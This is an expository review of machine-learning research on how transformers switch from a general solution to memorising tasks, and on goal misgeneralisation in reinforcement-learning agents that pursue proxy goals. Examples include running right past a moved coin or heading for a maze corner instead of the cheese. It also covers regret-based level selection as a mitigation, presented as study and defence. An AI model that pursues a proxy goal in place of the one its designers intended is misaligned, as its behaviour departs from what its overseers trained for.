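Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained eight-layer transformers for 500,000 steps on task pools of different sizes. To detect which solution a network had learned, they measured the average squared difference between its predictions and those of each formula. With up to about 64 tasks, the networks matched the memorising formula and did badly on new tasks. With larger pools, their predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and they did much better on new tasks than the memorising formula would.

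They then gave the networks more training on the same pools, with either larger batches or twice as many steps. The extra training made the predictions less like ridge regression with 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, and more like it with 32,768 or more. Raventós and colleagues call the point where the effect reverses the task-diversity threshold, and they expect the change there to become a sharp phase transition as training increases without limit.

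A smaller, four-layer network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which stayed in that range when Raventós and colleagues extended training from 500,000 to 2 million steps. With pools of up to 1,024 tasks, these small networks moved towards ridge regression and then turned back towards memorising. The step at which they most resembled ridge regression grew roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. If that pattern had continued, networks with larger pools would also have turned back before training ended, but they kept approaching ridge regression.

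The threshold also depends on task length and weight decay. It rose from about 16,000 to about 65,000 tasks as the length of each task went from 8 numbers to 32. Stronger weight decay lowered it, though the networks then predicted less accurately. The experiments provide little evidence about the effect of learning rate, because the researchers always chose the largest rate at which training was stable.

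### A general solution that appears and then gives way

A network's final state does not show how it changed during training. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) followed two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights through 150,000 training steps without weight decay, using pools of 1 to 32,768 tasks and an unlimited supply of tasks. At saved checkpoints they measured the loss on new tasks, which falls if a network approaches ridge regression and rises again if it starts to memorise the training tasks.

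| Tasks in the pool | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Behaviour at step 150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorising |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorising |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorising |
| 256 | 29,700 | Between the two |
| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge regression |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | Ridge regression |
| Unlimited | 150,000 | Ridge regression |

With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it. With 362 or more, they were still close to it when training stopped. Panwar and colleagues had noticed this temporary phase in 2024, and Singh and colleagues had found something similar in a classification task in 2023.

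The threshold here is in the hundreds of tasks, far below the 16,384 or more in the 2023 study, although both studies trained on a similar number of prompts. The studies differed in network depth and width, noise, and learning rate schedule. A threshold therefore depends on the whole training set-up, as the edges in weight decay do. Carroll and colleagues started every network from the same random weights, so the odds of each outcome are unknown.

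Carroll and colleagues also looked for the change by recording every network's predictions on the same 512 prompts throughout training and finding the main directions in which these predictions varied. The analysis used neither formula, but one of the directions it found corresponded to the difference between memorising and ridge regression. For intermediate pools, the path of the predictions bent towards ridge regression on its way to the memorising solution. As they point out, random drift can produce similar bends, so the bends are evidence mainly because they coincide with the dips in the loss on new tasks.

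### Why the less accurate solution comes first

Memorising eventually replaces ridge regression because it gives a lower training loss. It is harder to explain why a network would learn ridge regression first. Carroll and colleagues propose that training trades loss against complexity, as Bayesian inference does. With little data, this trade-off favours a simple solution over a complicated one that is slightly more accurate, but accuracy matters more as data accumulate. They estimated complexity with the local learning coefficient, which is low when many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. The memorising networks became more complex as the pool grew, and their complexity passed that of ridge regression at about the pool sizes where the temporary phase began. Above 32 tasks, however, their measured complexity stopped rising, which the theory did not predict.

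Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same idea into a quantitative model. They tested it on regression, on a classification task, and on a task of estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn. In all three they placed each network on a scale from 0, where its predictions match the general solution, to 1, where they match the memorising one. Their model predicts this position from the balance

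η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔC

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the memorising solution's advantage in training loss, and ΔC is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constant γ sets how fast evidence accumulates, and α, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. An S-shaped function turns η into the memorising solution's share of the prediction, which is one half when η = 0. The switch therefore comes at step

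N* = (ΔC/γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

Adding tasks raises ΔC, because there is more to store, and lowers ΔL, because the two solutions become more alike. Both changes delay the switch. If α were 0.5, doubling ΔC and halving ΔL would multiply the waiting time by 16. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the waiting time did grow faster than the number of tasks.

With only three constants fitted per setting, the predicted shares correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the measured positions, including for runs not used in the fitting. The weak point is ΔC, because Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each solution's complexity by compressing its computer code and data, and this may not reflect how hard the solution is for a transformer to learn. The model also describes only what networks predict, not what changes inside them.

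Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer a rival explanation that doesn't involve competition between two solutions. They argue that ridge regression is approximately an unfinished version of the memorising solution. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, such as the average and spread of the tasks, and these are nearly enough for ridge regression. To recognise individual tasks, a network must also learn the finer irregularities that any finite pool of tasks has by chance. In regression, they found the same sequence of general and then memorised predictions in networks whose internal features were fixed at random. These networks could not have formed new circuits, so the sequence does not require competition between circuits.

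They also tested the idea on 12-layer transformers, using pools of 256 tasks that had the same average and spread but differed in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. With ordinary kurtosis, the transformers approached ridge regression and then memorised. Reducing the relevant statistic to 30% of its usual value delayed memorising, and removing it made the transformers keep the general solution throughout training. The number of tasks therefore does not fully measure variety, just as the number of sums did not in modular arithmetic.

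### Two critical numbers of tasks

Another prediction task provides direct evidence of competing circuits. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on ten-state Markov chains, which are random sequences where the current state alone fixes the odds of the next one. The best general solution counts which states have followed the current one earlier in the prompt. The memorising solution identifies which training chain produced the prompt and uses the odds memorised for that chain.

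Gibson and colleagues identified the circuits by cutting connections one at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed. The general circuit is an induction head, in which two attention layers find earlier occurrences of the current state and read off which state came next. The memorising circuit encodes each pair of neighbouring states, averages the codes over the prompt into one vector, and uses that vector to retrieve that chain's transition probabilities. When the researchers replaced this vector with one from another chain's prompt, the network's predictions followed the other chain.

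Below about 94 chains, the networks memorised without forming the induction head. Above that number, the induction head formed first. The time it took to form did not depend on the number of chains, but memorising took longer with more chains, so the number of chains affected which solution came first. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on chance. Among 64 networks trained on 94 chains with different random seeds, some formed the induction head early, and others still had none after 50,000 steps.

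Two interventions support this account. When the researchers slowed the learning of the general circuit by shrinking the gradient for one of its parts, which is like lowering the learning rate for that part alone, the critical number roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain it was reading, the critical number rose about tenfold.

The second critical number is about 7,000 chains. Between 94 and 7,000, the network learns the general solution but eventually loses it. The time before the network starts to beat the general solution on its training data grows roughly as 1/(7,000 − number of chains)², so it quadruples each time the distance to 7,000 halves. Above 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect the general solution to last indefinitely. They extrapolated this number from a fitted curve, because no experiment can run forever. A separate estimate, based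 on the share of chains the networks memorised, gave about 5,000.

The regression experiments show a similar order of outcomes. The threshold Raventós and colleagues measured resembles the higher of these two numbers, because it separates networks that move back towards memorising from those that do not.

### When more training helps

Longer training improves the general solution, but it also gives the network time to memorise the training tasks. When the pool of tasks is small, memorising them lowers the loss a lot and requires little storage, so with extra steps the network soon loses the general solution. When the pool is large, memorising lowers the loss less and takes longer, so the same number of steps mostly improves the general solution. Whether another 100,000 steps help or harm depends on the pool and on how long the network has already trained.

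Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, found the same reversal in a simplified single-layer attention model whose training they could calculate exactly. Longer training raised the loss on new tasks when the model had trained on 10 tasks and lowered it when there were 100. In this model each task comes with only one prompt, so more tasks also mean more data. The result supports the idea that the effect of longer training depends on the training set, but it can't show whether the variety of tasks or the amount of data is responsible.

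### Why some networks never leave the general solution

The trade-off between loss and complexity should eventually favour memorising for any finite pool of tasks, because memorising always has a lower loss. But networks above the threshold were still using ridge regression when training stopped. Carroll and colleagues considered several possible reasons and reached no firm conclusion.

The networks may lack the capacity to memorise so many tasks. Storage space alone is unlikely to be the limit, since a pool of 362 regression tasks contains 2,896 numbers and Carroll and colleagues' networks had 2.65 million weights. Retrieving the right task may be harder than storing it. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, Gibson and colleagues found that removing one layer from the part that retrieves the odds cut the critical number of chains tenfold. For regression, Raventós and colleagues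 found that making their small network wider or deeper raised the threshold, as a capacity limit would predict, but widening their larger network made no difference.

Another possibility is that training was too short. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that extra training above the threshold only brings networks closer to the general solution. In their urn task, networks kept drifting slowly towards memorising even with many tasks. The 2-million-step runs of Raventós and colleagues suggest the opposite, but their learning rate fell during training, which can make a network look settled when it is still changing slowly.

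Long training may also make a network less able to learn anything new, or gradient descent may not follow the Bayesian trade-off. Much longer runs at a constant learning rate would help decide between these explanations. The threshold should keep rising with longer runs if the networks were under-trained, but level off at a value that depends on network size if capacity is the limit.

### What this means for persistence

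With 128 tasks, Carroll and colleagues' network did best on new tasks at step 14,700, about a tenth of the way through training. By then it had learned a method that worked on tasks it had never seen, but memorising later replaced that method even though the pool of tasks and the training objective stayed the same. In Gibson and colleagues' networks, the general circuit can last far longer with just under 7,000 chains and still be temporary. A mechanism can therefore be useful and stable for a long time before it is replaced. Whether the network could still learn another solution with a lower training loss is a better predictor of whether the mechanism will last.

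Like the networks that learned modular addition, these transformers predict values and do not pursue outcomes. Swapping the vector in the memorising circuit changes the predictions much as replacing the goal in an agent's goal slot would change its behaviour, but the vector only identifies a source of data. Training could replace a goal for the same reason it replaced ridge regression, if another disposition earned more reward, but an agent's actions also affect the data it learns from.

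The evidence for a band depends on whether training time or the number of tasks varies. As training gets longer, the transformer's use of the general solution rises and then falls, but only with an intermediate number of tasks. As the number of tasks grows, the general solution becomes more likely and lasts longer, with no decline even when tasks are unlimited. The number of tasks therefore has a threshold, as Carlsmith's argument about varied environments would suggest.

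## CoinRun and maze agents: how many varied levels it takes to learn the intended goal

A transformer trained on enough different tasks learns a method that also works on new ones. Reinforcement learning agents need variety for the same reason, but skill alone does not determine what they pursue. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. For example, a mouse trained with the cheese always in one corner of the maze might still head there after the cheese has moved.

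In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, whereas an agent that gets stuck or wanders at random has lost the skill as well. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from rewarding the wrong thing by mistake, because the reward is correct throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the agent still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, at least after a little extra tuning. The paper's definition concerns behaviour and does not require an internal representation of a goal.

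### Many levels build skill

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the video game CoinRun to measure how many levels an agent must train on before it can handle new ones. The character starts at the far left, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited. Agents that trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000.

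*Understanding RL Vision* (2020) gives success rates for longer training, about two billion steps in the main run. The figures below are averages over two networks.

| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% |

When trained on 100 levels, the network seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each level, and it relied on irrelevant background objects. With more training levels, its features increasingly corresponded to things that matter in the game, such as enemies, obstacles and coins. Two researchers judged about 20% of the features they inspected to be interpretable at 100 levels and 84% at 100,000, though they describe these ratings as subjective and noisy.

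In all these levels, however, the coin was at the far right. Training on more such levels makes an agent better at getting there, but provides no evidence about whether the intended goal is the coin or the far right.

### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the end of the level, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible spot. The agents avoided obstacles as competently as before, but they ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralisation.

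Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The 100,000 varied layouts had not prevented it, and they conclude that "diversity of a different sort is needed". They tried no share between zero and 2%, so the experiment does not show how few such levels would have been enough.

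To narrow down what the agents had learned instead, the researchers let the character pass through the wall that normally closes off the right-hand end of the level. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, so it was moving right rather than heading for the wall. The same network also contains a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates peaked just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts of the network had learned different substitutes for the coin, which makes it hard to speak of a single goal stored in the agent.

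How far the coin or cheese has to move in training for agents to learn to pursue it depends on the game. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, they varied the coin's position in training only within the last fifth of the level, and the agents then pursued coins anywhere in the level. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and gradually enlarged it. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

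### Shields and apples

In CoinRun the wrong goal depends on where the coin is. Shah and colleagues also built a small grid world where the wrong goal depends on how long the agent plays. The agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points, but when a monster hits a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and then focus on apples.

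Some agents trained on 25-step episodes and others on 100- or 200-step episodes, but all were tested on 200-step episodes. Monsters are nearly always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does almost as well in that time as one that prefers them only when it needs them. In the test, the agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and gathered fewer apples. Those trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields no more often than a random agent would.

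Longer episodes helped because they added situations without monsters to the training data, not because the agents trained for longer. Every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which point its performance had levelled off. The agents from short episodes still ate some apples, so their behaviour lay between the intended goal and a constant preference for shields.

Longer training alone can supply the missing situations if the agent's own actions create them. In another grid world, an agent earns points by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more points. Once it was skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees, then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent cut down every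 tree and could not recover.

### How rare the telling levels can be

The 2% result doesn't show how the outcome changes at much smaller shares, which Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A proxy goal earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but diverges from it elsewhere. They call a level distinguishing if a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still fall short on the intended goal. A maze with cheese in the corner is not distinguishing, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese.

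The three environments are grids of 13 by 13 squares with random walls. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training draws levels at random from this fixed mix. The last column gives the approximate share at which ordinary training began to produce the intended goal reliably.

| Environment | What earns reward | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
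|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Collecting keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents were still skilled. They did well on ordinary levels, and on distinguishing levels their success at the proxy goal rose as their success at the intended goal fell. In the keys environment, this meant carrying more keys than there were chests to open. These results are from the end of training, and an agent in the corner environment passes through several stages before that point.

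The thresholds are large in absolute terms. The published settings imply that each run in the corner environment drew about 1.6 million mazes. At a share of 1%, the agent saw roughly 16,000 mazes with the cheese somewhere else, and it still learned to head for the corner. The CoinRun agent needed only about 2,000 levels with a randomly placed coin, so no fixed number of such examples is enough in general.

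One reason is that some proxies are easier to learn than others. The dish environment originally gave the network six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, to make the dish more prominent. With one copy of each, ordinary training was fairly robust even when only a small share of levels distinguished the dish from the cheese, and extra copies made it much less robust. Langosco and colleagues had seen a similar preference for colour over shape, although nothing in training favoured either. They rewarded a mouse for reaching a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. A threshold of 1% or 10% therefore applies to a particular combination of task, network and display, much as the task-diversity threshold did for transformers.

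### Why a nearly optimal agent can have the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain the thresholds with a theorem about training that, like real training, stops slightly short of the best possible policy. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels and ε the shortfall in average return that training allows, with returns scaled from 0 to 1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly and still counts as nearly optimal.

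Suppose the best policy earns 1 in every maze, and training accepts any policy that averages at least 0.98, so ε is 0.02. The cheese is away from the corner in 10 of 1,000 training mazes, so α is 0.01. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns 1 in 990 mazes and, at worst, 0 in the other 10, so it averages 0.99 and training accepts it. After training, the cheese is away from the corner in 900 of 1,000 mazes, and the same mouse averages 0.10. If the cheese had been away from the corner in 50 of the training mazes, the mouse would have averaged 0.95 in training, and training would have had to continue.

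The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but which policy training finds depends on the network and the algorithm. A share of distinguishing levels above ε does not guarantee safety either. If the mouse often passed the cheese on its way to the corner and lost only 0.3 per distinguishing maze, its average loss with 50 such mazes would be 0.015, again within the tolerance. With no distinguishing levels, even perfect training does not ensure that the agent learns the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar result for that case. If two goals require the same behaviour in every training situation but diverge sharply elsewhere, a method guaranteed only to produce capable agents that do well in training may produce one with the wrong goal.

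Longer training should reduce the tolerated shortfall and so lower the threshold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this only in the dish environment, with three seeds. At a share of 0.1%, agents gradually stopped heading for the dish as training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. Longer training helped less at smaller shares, and even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match the results that most level-choosing methods achieved in 200 million. In this test, extra training made up for only some of the missing variety.

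### Choosing levels by regret

A training method can search for rare levels by using regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. In the example above, the corner-seeking mouse has no regret in 990 mazes and a regret of up to 1 in the other 10. If a program sorts the mazes by regret and trains the mouse on those with the highest regret, the share of distinguishing mazes in training rises from 1% to almost 100%. This is the share that matters for the theorem, so running to the corner is no longer nearly optimal.

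The ideal version is minimax regret, which means choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. An agent that sees the whole level can in principle act optimally in each one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem states that a policy within ε of that ideal has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including one where the cheese has moved. The theorem assumes that the program can find the levels with the highest regret, that the agent can train on them, and that the reward is correct there.

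They compared two practical approximations with ordinary training. One keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high regret and trains on those. The other also adds slightly edited copies of the stored levels. In the corner environment, both worked at a share of 1%, where ordinary training failed. When it could use the exact best return for every level, the editing method worked in all three environments at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. All methods took the same number of training steps, but these two also played extra levels to score them, which roughly doubled the running time.

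Picking the levels where the agent gets the lowest return is simpler than using regret, but it fails because it fills the store with mazes in which walls cut off the cheese completely. These mazes made up about 80% of the store for most training mixes, compared with 18% of the ordinary mazes that the program generated. No policy can get any reward in such a maze, so the agent had nothing to learn from. Regret avoids this problem because the best possible return in these mazes is also zero, which makes their regret zero.

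### Where regret fails

The searching methods also have thresholds, though these are generally lower. Neither method can store a distinguishing level it never encounters, and the standard editing method could copy such levels but not create them. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese freely, the agent learned the intended goal even with no distinguishing levels in the original mix. This approach requires a designer who knows which kind of change matters or happens to include it. Mapping performance with the cheese in 122 positions also revealed some where an otherwise successful agent still failed.

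A more serious problem is that the best possible return is usually unknown. A common estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved in the level so far. Suppose the agent could open three chests in a level, but has never opened more than one and now regularly opens one. Its estimated regret is zero, although it is missing two chests. This seems to be why the editing method, using this estimate, did worse than ordinary training in the keys environment, where agents rarely achieve high returns on distinguishing levels by chance.

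Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, confirm that existing estimates of regret miss challenging levels. Their new estimate identifies these levels better and, combined with a new way of generating levels, outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments. They aimed to improve performance in new levels generally, so the results do not establish how well the method would correct a wrong goal.

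Even exact regret can be a poor guide for choosing levels when the agent cannot see everything. If the cheese is behind one of two identical doors, no policy can always choose correctly, so some regret remains however long the agent trains. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that once regret elsewhere has fallen to this amount, the program selects only levels where the agent cannot improve. A wrong goal that causes less regret than the doors could then survive in the levels the program no longer selects.

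### Between skill and the intended goal

Varying the layouts teaches an agent to get around, while varying the coin's position relative to the end of the level determines which goal it pursues. In CoinRun, an agent trained on 100 layouts fails more than a third of new levels, so it has little skill to apply to the wrong goal. An agent trained on 100,000 layouts with the coin in a fixed position can handle almost any level, but it runs past the coin when the coin is moved. If the coin is placed randomly in at least 2% of those 100,000 layouts, the agent mostly goes for the coin.

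If a designer increased the number of levels and the variety of coin positions together, starting from very little of either, competent pursuit of the wrong goal would probably rise and then fall. This band would differ from the one in the band hypothesis because above its upper edge the agent would be just as goal-directed, with only its target changed. The lower edge is also an inference from separate studies. Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of levels with the coin fixed, and Langosco and colleagues varied the coin's position with the number of levels fixed. To locate both edges, an experimenter would have to vary the two together and check at each combination whether the agent can navigate and where it goes.

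A high share of distinguishing levels can also reduce the variety of the training levels. In the keys environment, agents that trained only on levels with many keys and few chests did worse on the ordinary levels with few keys and many chests, which they had never seen.

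## A gridworld agent trained in stages: when a simple habit gives way to goal-seeking

An agent that ends up pursuing the intended goal may have pursued something else earlier in training. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) followed a simulated mouse through training in a simplified version of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' cheese-in-the-corner game. The mouse first learned a crude habit, then usually learned to head for the corner, and finally went for the cheese. It stayed in each stage for a long time, then switched abruptly to the next. Elliott and colleagues explain the switches with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that predicts when a learner should switch from a simple solution to a more complex and more accurate one.

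### The grid and the training rule

The grid measures 13 by 13 squares, with walls along the border and no obstacles in the 11 by 11 interior. At each step the mouse moves up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The only reward is 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. There are only 14,520 ways to place the mouse and the cheese, so the researchers could compute the exact regret of any policy, which is its average shortfall from the best possible return.

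The policy is a network with 15 convolutional layers, a design common in image recognition, and takes the whole grid as input. Elliott and colleagues trained it with plain REINFORCE, using 9,600 episodes per update. A full run had 8,138 updates at a constant learning rate.

The researchers varied two settings. The first, α, is the share of episodes in which the cheese can be anywhere; in the rest, it is in the top left corner. The second is the discount factor γ. A mouse that takes T steps to reach the cheese earns γ^(T−1), so a lower γ penalizes delay more. Taking 30 steps instead of 20 lowers the reward by 0.15 at γ = 0.97 but only 0.08 at γ = 0.99. They trained 14 or 15 networks with different random seeds for each combination of four α values from 0.4 to 0.7 and three γ values (0.97, 0.98 and 0.99).

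### Three plateaus

At every setting, the mouse soon began to move up half the time and left half the time, wherever the cheese was. This drift always ends in the top left corner, so the mouse finds any cheese there, although it wastes moves bumping into walls. It finds cheese elsewhere only by chance. If the cheese is three squares up and three to the left, away from the walls, the mouse reaches it in 20 cases out of 64.

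In most runs, the mouse then learned to seek the corner. It still never moved right or down, but it stopped bumping into walls, and if the cheese lay on a shortest route to the corner, the mouse took that route. A mouse following this rule reaches 29% of randomly placed cheeses. In the last stage, the mouse took a shortest route to the cheese, wherever the cheese was.

The table gives the average return a mouse would earn by following each rule exactly, at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. The last column gives Elliott and colleagues' complexity measure, averaged over 25 networks trained at those settings.

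| Stage | What the mouse does | Average return | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Moves up or left at random | 0.35 | 28 |
| Corner-seeking | Heads for the corner, through the cheese when possible | 0.49 | 126 |
| Cheese-seeking | Goes straight to the cheese | 0.86 | 329 |

Elliott and colleagues counted a network as in a stage when its action probabilities were close enough to the stage's rule. Making this threshold moderately stricter only slightly changed when networks switched stages. A few networks also passed through a partial form of cheese-seeking, in which the mouse behaved optimally only when the cheese was on one side of it.

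### Complexity as room to vary the weights

A mouse that drifts for hundreds of updates is passing up better policies. Singular learning theory, which Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, attributes such delays to the amount of room that each solution has in the space of possible weights. Consider all the settings of the weights near a solution whose loss is at most ε higher. Their volume V(ε) shrinks as ε does, and for small ε it usually follows

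V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A low λ means that many nearby settings work almost as well, so the solution needs little precision and counts as simple.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples with two weights. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the nearly optimal settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1 and halving ε halves the area. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, either weight can change freely while the other is zero. The area is then proportional to ε^(1/4), and halving ε leaves 84% of the area. Each halving of ε takes one extra bit of precision in the first case and a quarter of a bit in the second.

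When the loss curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl, λ is half the number of weights. In a neural network, the weights can change in many directions without affecting the output, so λ is usually far lower. In reinforcement learning, regret takes the place of loss. A cheese-seeking mouse depends on the picture of the grid, but a drifting mouse ignores it, so many of the weights that process the picture should be free to vary in the drifting mouse.

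### The free energy formula

The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner. Instead of holding one set of weights, this learner assigns a degree of belief to every possible set. After n episodes, its belief in the weights w is proportional to

φ(w) × exp(−n Gₙ(w))

where φ(w) is its belief before any episodes and Gₙ(w) is the average regret of w, as estimated from the n episodes. Weights whose regret exceeds that of the best nearby weights by much more than 1/n lose almost all their belief. Around a solution w₀ with coefficient λ, the surviving volume is therefore about (1/n)^λ, and the total belief in the region U around it is proportional to about exp(−n Gₙ(w₀)) × n^(−λ). The free energy is minus the natural logarithm of this total:

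Fₙ(U) = n Gₙ(w₀) + λ log n

The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. The term n Gₙ(w₀) penalises poor performance and grows in proportion to the number of episodes, while λ log n penalises complexity and grows much more slowly. With few episodes, the learner can therefore favour a simple policy despite its higher regret, but with enough episodes it favours the policy with lower regret. Carroll and colleagues used the same trade-off to explain why transformers learn ridge regression before they memorise their tasks.

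Watanabe derived the formula for learning from a fixed source of data. Elliott and colleagues proved a version for reinforcement learning, where the agent's own changing policy generates the data. Their proof requires that no episode can beat the best possible return through luck, which holds in the grid because every move has a fixed effect. For solutions that are not the best overall, such as the drift, the formula also requires a limit on how much the estimated regret fluctuates, which must be checked case by case.

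### The critical sample size

Suppose a simple policy has regret G₁ and complexity λ₁, while a more complex one has lower regret G₂ and higher complexity λ₂. Subtracting their free energies gives

F₁ − F₂ = n(G₁ − G₂) − (λ₂ − λ₁) log n

The simple policy is ahead while this difference is negative. It becomes positive at the critical sample size n*, where

n*/log n* = (λ₂ − λ₁)/(G₁ − G₂)

For example, with complexities of 28 and 126, close to those of the drift and corner-seeking, and a round 0.1 for the regret gap, the right-hand side is 98/0.1 = 980, which gives an n* of about 8,900. After 1,000 episodes the difference is 100 − 677 = −577, so the learner has almost no belief in the better policy. Evidence that accumulates smoothly can still produce an abrupt switch. Fifty episodes before n*, the learner favours the simple policy by more than 80 to 1, and fifty episodes after it, the learner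 favours the complex policy by as much.

Doubling every reward doubles the regret gap to 0.2. The complexities stay the same, because multiplying regret by a constant changes the volumes of good weights but not how fast they shrink. The right-hand side falls to 490 and n* to about 4,100. Larger rewards give each episode more influence on this learner, so every switch happens earlier. The order of the stages barely changes, because all the regret gaps grow by the same factor.

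These results hold for the Bayesian learner, but nobody has proved that they hold for gradient descent. Elliott and colleagues did not vary the size of the rewards. Doing so would probably have had little effect on their networks, because their optimizer, Adam, largely cancels any constant factor in the gradients.

### What the measurements support

To estimate λ, Elliott and colleagues started from a network's weights at one point in training. They repeatedly adjusted the weights with gradient steps and random noise, while a pull towards the starting point kept them nearby. The estimate is the average rise in regret multiplied by 1,000. They applied the method to 25 networks trained at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, settings chosen because they most often produced all three stages.

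As the theory predicts, the estimate rose sharply whenever regret dropped. The stage averages of 28, 126 and 329 are well separated, although individual networks varied widely in the two later stages (standard deviations of 47 and 85). The ranking of the stages is more trustworthy than the exact values. Lau and colleagues found the method accurate in deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights, where mathematicians can calculate λ, but in most networks the true value is unknown and only comparisons between similar networks are informative. In the gridworld, an estimate of 329 means that the noise raised regret by 0.33 on average, almost the whole gap of 0.37 between cheese-seeking and corner-seeking, but λ is defined in terms of very small rises.

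Researchers have since used the same coefficient on much larger systems. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports its use on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on a 9-billion-weight reward model, a network that scores another model's outputs.

### When the middle stage disappears

Some networks went straight from drifting to cheese-seeking without learning to seek the corner. All networks did this at γ = 0.99 with α = 0.6 or 0.7, and some did at γ = 0.98 with α = 0.7.

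The formula accounts for the direction of this effect. With a higher γ, the drift's wasted moves reduce the return less, and with a higher α, missing cheese outside the corner reduces it more. Both changes shrink the benefit of switching from drifting to corner-seeking relative to the benefit of then switching to cheese-seeking. If the benefit of corner-seeking is too small, the Bayesian learner never favours it.

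The size of the effect fits less well. The Bayesian learner favours corner-seeking at some point only if switching to it adds less complexity per unit of regret saved than the later switch to cheese-seeking. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) states an equivalent condition for successive stages in a small supervised network. In the table, the switch to corner-seeking adds 98 units of complexity and saves 0.14 of regret, or about 700 units per unit of regret. The switch to cheese-seeking adds 203 and saves 0.37, or about 540. The Bayesian learner would therefore skip corner-seeking at these settings, yet 23 of the 25 networks passed through it.

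Elliott and colleagues also found that complexity rose at different rates in the two switches. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance was about one in 10,000. They used this result to show that their measure does more than track regret. The result also suggests that either the estimates of λ are distorted or gradient descent does not choose between solutions as the Bayesian learner does. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so it may reach corner-seeking simply because that solution is close to the drift, while the Bayesian learner can shift its belief to any solution.

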